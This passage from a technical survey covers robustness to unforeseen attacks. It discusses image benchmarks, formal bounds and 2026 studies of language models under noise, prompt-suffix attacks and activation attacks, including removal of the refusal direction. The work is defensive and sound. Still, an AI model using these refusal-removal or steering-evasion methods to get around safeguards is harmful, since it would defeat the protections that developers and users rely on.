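The sizes of a warp and a pixel change have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues calibrated the attacks by the damage they do. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)$ be a model's accuracy under attack $A$ at size $\epsilon_k$, and let $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)$ be the best accuracy that training against $A$ itself can achieve. The model's score is

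$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)} .$$

A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained for that attack. Kang and colleagues averaged the scores for six attacks other than L∞ and L2 to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

Training harder against the wrong attack eventually made things worse. As the L∞ training budget rose from 4 to 32, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.9% to 70.8%. Anyone testing only with L∞ attacks would have seen steady progress. (In Casper and colleagues' image experiments, too, training on input attacks left most checkpoints less robust to unfamiliar ones.)

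L2 training did better, raising the average from 14.0 to 50.7. Adding the similar L∞ attack to L2 training doubled the compute but raised the average only to 50.9. Random changes helped a little. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each image, raised a standard classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. A later revision of the benchmark has nineteen attacks outside the usual Lp limits, eighteen of them new, which makes it harder for a defence to do well by matching only a few.

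Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, gave the problem a formal definition. The developer trains against a source set of perturbations $S$, and the attacker draws from a target set $T$. The attack is foreseen if $T$ lies inside $S$, and unforeseen if $T$ contains $S$ and more. Their bound uses the variation of the features $h(x)$ that the network computes before its final classifier:

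$$V(h,T)=\mathbb E_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The loss under $T$ exceeds the loss under $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$, the variation over $T$. The developer cannot measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so the method penalises variation over $S$ instead and relies on the two being related. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to L2 training raised accuracy against a union of attacks from 0.33% to 9.25% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 88.49% to 85.75%.

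A linear example shows when reducing the source variation can fail to reduce the target variation. Suppose $h(x)=Wx$, and the developer trains against shifts of up to ε in every direction. If the attacker has a budget of 2ε, the target variation is exactly twice the source variation, so reducing one reduces the other. But suppose the developer trains only against shifts along one direction $\hat r$. Training can then bring the source variation to zero by making $W\hat r=0$, without changing the effect of a perpendicular shift. The developer therefore gets no guarantee about other directions from this argument, even if training succeeds completely.

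### Mismatched disturbances in language models

Three 2026 papers test language models under more than one kind of disturbance and measure whether robustness to one kind comes with robustness to another. None of them compares random, directional and optimised perturbations during training.

#### Independent noise and a shared direction

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, trained language models with 27.5 million parameters. They did not perturb anything during training. They added a penalty that keeps an attention calculation away from settings where a small change in its input has an unstable effect. They then disturbed each token's embedding $x_t$ in one of two ways:

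$$x_t'=x_t+\varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_t'=x_t+\sigma a_t v,\quad a_t\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The noise on the left is independent for each token. The noise on the right moves every token along the same random unit vector $v$, but by a different amount for each token. The table shows the factor by which each disturbance multiplied the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between.

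| Text and disturbance | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText, noise, σ = 0.05 | 51.1 | 55.8 |
| WikiText, noise, σ = 0.25 | 775.8 | 364.9 |
| WikiText, shared direction, σ = 1.5 | 59.5 | 50.9 |
| WikiText, shared direction, σ = 6 | 419.1 | 273.2 |
| SimpleBooks, noise, σ = 0.05 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| SimpleBooks, noise, σ = 0.25 | 413.5 | 130.9 |
| SimpleBooks, shared direction, σ = 1.5 | 41.1 | 23.3 |
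| SimpleBooks, shared direction, σ = 6 | 250.7 | 108.0 |

The penalty helped against both kinds of disturbance, except at the smallest noise level, so a method can protect against disturbances it doesn't match. But these disturbances are so severe that the result has little practical meaning. At the highest noise level on WikiText, both models have essentially stopped working: the ordinary model's perplexity is about 12,000 and the penalised model's is about 5,700. Guessing uniformly from their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would give a perplexity of 8,192.

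The two disturbances' σ values are not directly comparable, so we convert them to lengths. The embeddings have 384 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 4.9, while the shared shift with σ = 6 has a root-mean-square length of 6. The noise did more damage despite being shorter. This result is only weak evidence about directions chosen to cause failure, because $v$ is random. The shift also changes many tokens only slightly, since $a_t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time.

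#### Noise at the level of characters or words

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) added noise to the text rather than the activations, by replacing random characters or deleting random words. At the same corruption rate, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words, because changing one character often makes the tokenizer split the whole word differently.

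Training a BERT sentence-embedding model with character noise increased the share of performance it retained at 10% character noise from 52% to 59%, but did not help against other kinds of noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors protected against character noise just as well and kept the model's robustness to missing words.

Tao and colleagues conclude that a developer can train a model to be robust to noise of a chosen scale, but their results for chat-style language models do not support this. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much noise changed the next-token probabilities, so lower values are better.

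| Further training | Under character noise | Under word deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| With character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| With word noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On these figures, training with word noise protected against character noise exactly as well as training with character noise did. The two rows average over different sets of models, though, nine for character noise and six for word noise. The baseline had no further training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. A third group trained on clean text for the same number of steps would settle this.

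The effect on accuracy also varied by task. Noise training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a sentiment task from 55% to 74% at the highest noise level, with no loss on clean text. On a news-topic task, the same model gained 5 points at that level but lost 4 on clean text.

#### Attacks on the prompt and on the activations

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate control channel. From the start of pretraining, an encoder reads a list of features describing the upcoming text, and the main model uses them to predict that text. Information cannot flow from the text back into the encoder. A developer steers the model toward a concept by setting the features directly.

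The attacker in these tests tries to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. Castillo and colleagues attacked the input in several ways, including GEPA, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a suffix for the prompt. They also attacked the activations by subtracting a direction for the concept from the residual stream, three quarters of the way through the network. They estimated this direction separately for each model as a difference of means. The table gives the share of the concept score that survived. For the attack on activations, it covers only strengths at which the model kept at least 80% of its fluency.

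| Model and steering method | Kept under GEPA (%) | Kept under subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 92 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26 | 89 |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19 | 84 |

The control channel was by far the most robust to text attacks, but it lost more of its effect than prompting did when the attacker changed the activations. Among three other methods applied after pretraining on the open models, steering with a difference-of-means vector lost 51% to 65% of its effect, fine-tuning on each concept lost 35% to 43%, and steering with a linear probe's direction lost 14% to 28%. The linear probe's direction had barely steered the models to begin with, however. The control channel lost 39%, in the middle of the group. The intervals are wide (the subtraction removed 17% to 46% of the control channel's effect), but there is no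 sign of the advantage it had against text attacks.

The attack also did more damage when it could reach more of the network. When Castillo and colleagues optimised four artificial token vectors at the input, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its steering. Each token in this model also supplies vectors to 14 internal layers. When the attacker could set those vectors freely too, the model kept 28%.

A 400-million-parameter version did better against subtraction, with a concept score of 1.33 at equal fluency, compared with 0.67 for the best method on a similar model without the control channel. But its steering was also much stronger before the subtraction, so the higher score isn't clear evidence of greater resistance. Castillo and colleagues did not subtract a random direction of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from subtracting the concept direction in particular and how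 much would come from any disturbance of that size.

These experiments concern topics rather than refusals, and the model was not trained on perturbations. The results still resemble Mishra and colleagues' finding that LAT completely stopped a text attack but barely affected steering. Robustness to prompts is weak evidence of robustness to changes in the activations.

### Ways to hedge

A developer who expects several kinds of attack can combine perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ by averaging their losses or by training on whichever is worst:

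$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{k}\pi_k\,\ell(h+\delta_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\ \max_{k}\ \ell(h+\delta_k).$$

The weights $\pi_k$ reflect how likely or serious each threat is. To save compute, the developer can draw one kind of perturbation at random for each example instead of computing them all. Taking the worst case requires computing every kind for every example, so the compute needed grows with the number of kinds.

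Suppose training uses whichever of three latent perturbations does the most damage: random noise, a shift along the refusal direction, or a perturbation found by a full gradient search. If all three have length ε, a successful search does at least as much damage as the other two, so training always picks its result and the method reduces to latent adversarial training (LAT). The other two matter only if the developer allows them to be larger. Even then, training may come to pick mostly one kind as the model learns to resist the rest.

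A third option is to keep part of the budget isotropic, as insurance against a threat perpendicular to every chosen direction. In the linear example, noise of length ε moves the output by a root-mean-square distance of

$$r=\frac{\epsilon\,\|W\|_F}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. No perturbation of length ε can move the output by more than $\epsilon\|W\|_F$, which is $\sqrt d\,r$. Keeping $r$ small therefore limits every possible attack, though only to within a factor of 64 when $d=4{,}096$. If the developer gives the noise half of the total variance, the factor rises to about 91. This is a weak guarantee, but training on chosen directions alone gives none.

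Some latent-space methods already combine disturbances to protect against more than one kind of attack. Xie and colleagues paired removal of the refusal direction with harmful openings, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the embeddings and later layers together, and Coalson and Hong removed every refusal direction they had found so far. Each combination protected better than a simpler version against at least one attack. But none of the three groups compared averaging with taking the worst case, or set aside part of the budget for noise.

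### A fair comparison

To find out whether matching the perturbation to the threat pays, a developer would start from one model and train several versions on the same data, with the same trainable weights. Each version adds something to the comparison:

| Perturbation in training | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of further training alone |
| Isotropic noise | The effect of any disturbance |
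| Noise with the activations' covariance | The effect of moving along directions in which activations normally vary |
| Shift along a random direction | The effect of confining the disturbance to one line |
| Shift against the refusal direction | The effect of choosing that line to match the threat |
| Gradient search for each prompt | The effect of optimising |
| Half refusal direction, half isotropic noise | The value of a hedge |

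The developer would run the comparison once with equal norms and once with equal damage. To equalize damage, they keep the adversarial search's budget fixed and lengthen each of the other perturbations until it raises the loss on refusals by the same amount, measured on the model before robustness training. If the refusal direction does better than a random one at equal norm but not at equal damage, its advantage comes from being more severe, and a longer random shift would work as well. If it does better in both comparisons, the direction itself matters. Noise may make the model's output incoherent before it does as much damage as the search. In that case the developer can't equalize the damage and should report that.

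The comparison should also account for compute. A LAT update takes about 11 times as many passes as an update with random noise. With the same compute, the developer could run about 11 times as many noise updates or try about 11 combinations of layer and variance. The developer should apply each method at the layer where it works best, tune all the methods on one set of attacks, and evaluate them on another.

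The final tests should include an attacker who recomputes the refusal direction from each trained model, which exposed a weakness in DeepRefusal on Llama-2. The attacker should also remove random directions of equal size as a control. Other attacks should resemble none of the training perturbations, such as persuasive rewriting, multi-turn conversations and brief fine-tuning. Some attacks should work without gradients, and some should combine a prompt with a change to the activations. The tests should run every attack at a range of strengths, because a model tested by Kang and colleagues seemed to resist elastic warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones.

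Detecting small differences between methods requires large samples. Reliably telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 430 requests per model if the two sets of results are independent. It also takes several training runs per method. Sheshadri and colleagues' runs took at most 12 hours on one GPU. With three runs of each version, and both calibrations where they differ, the design above needs 36 runs, or at most 18 days on a single GPU, not counting tuning and attacks.
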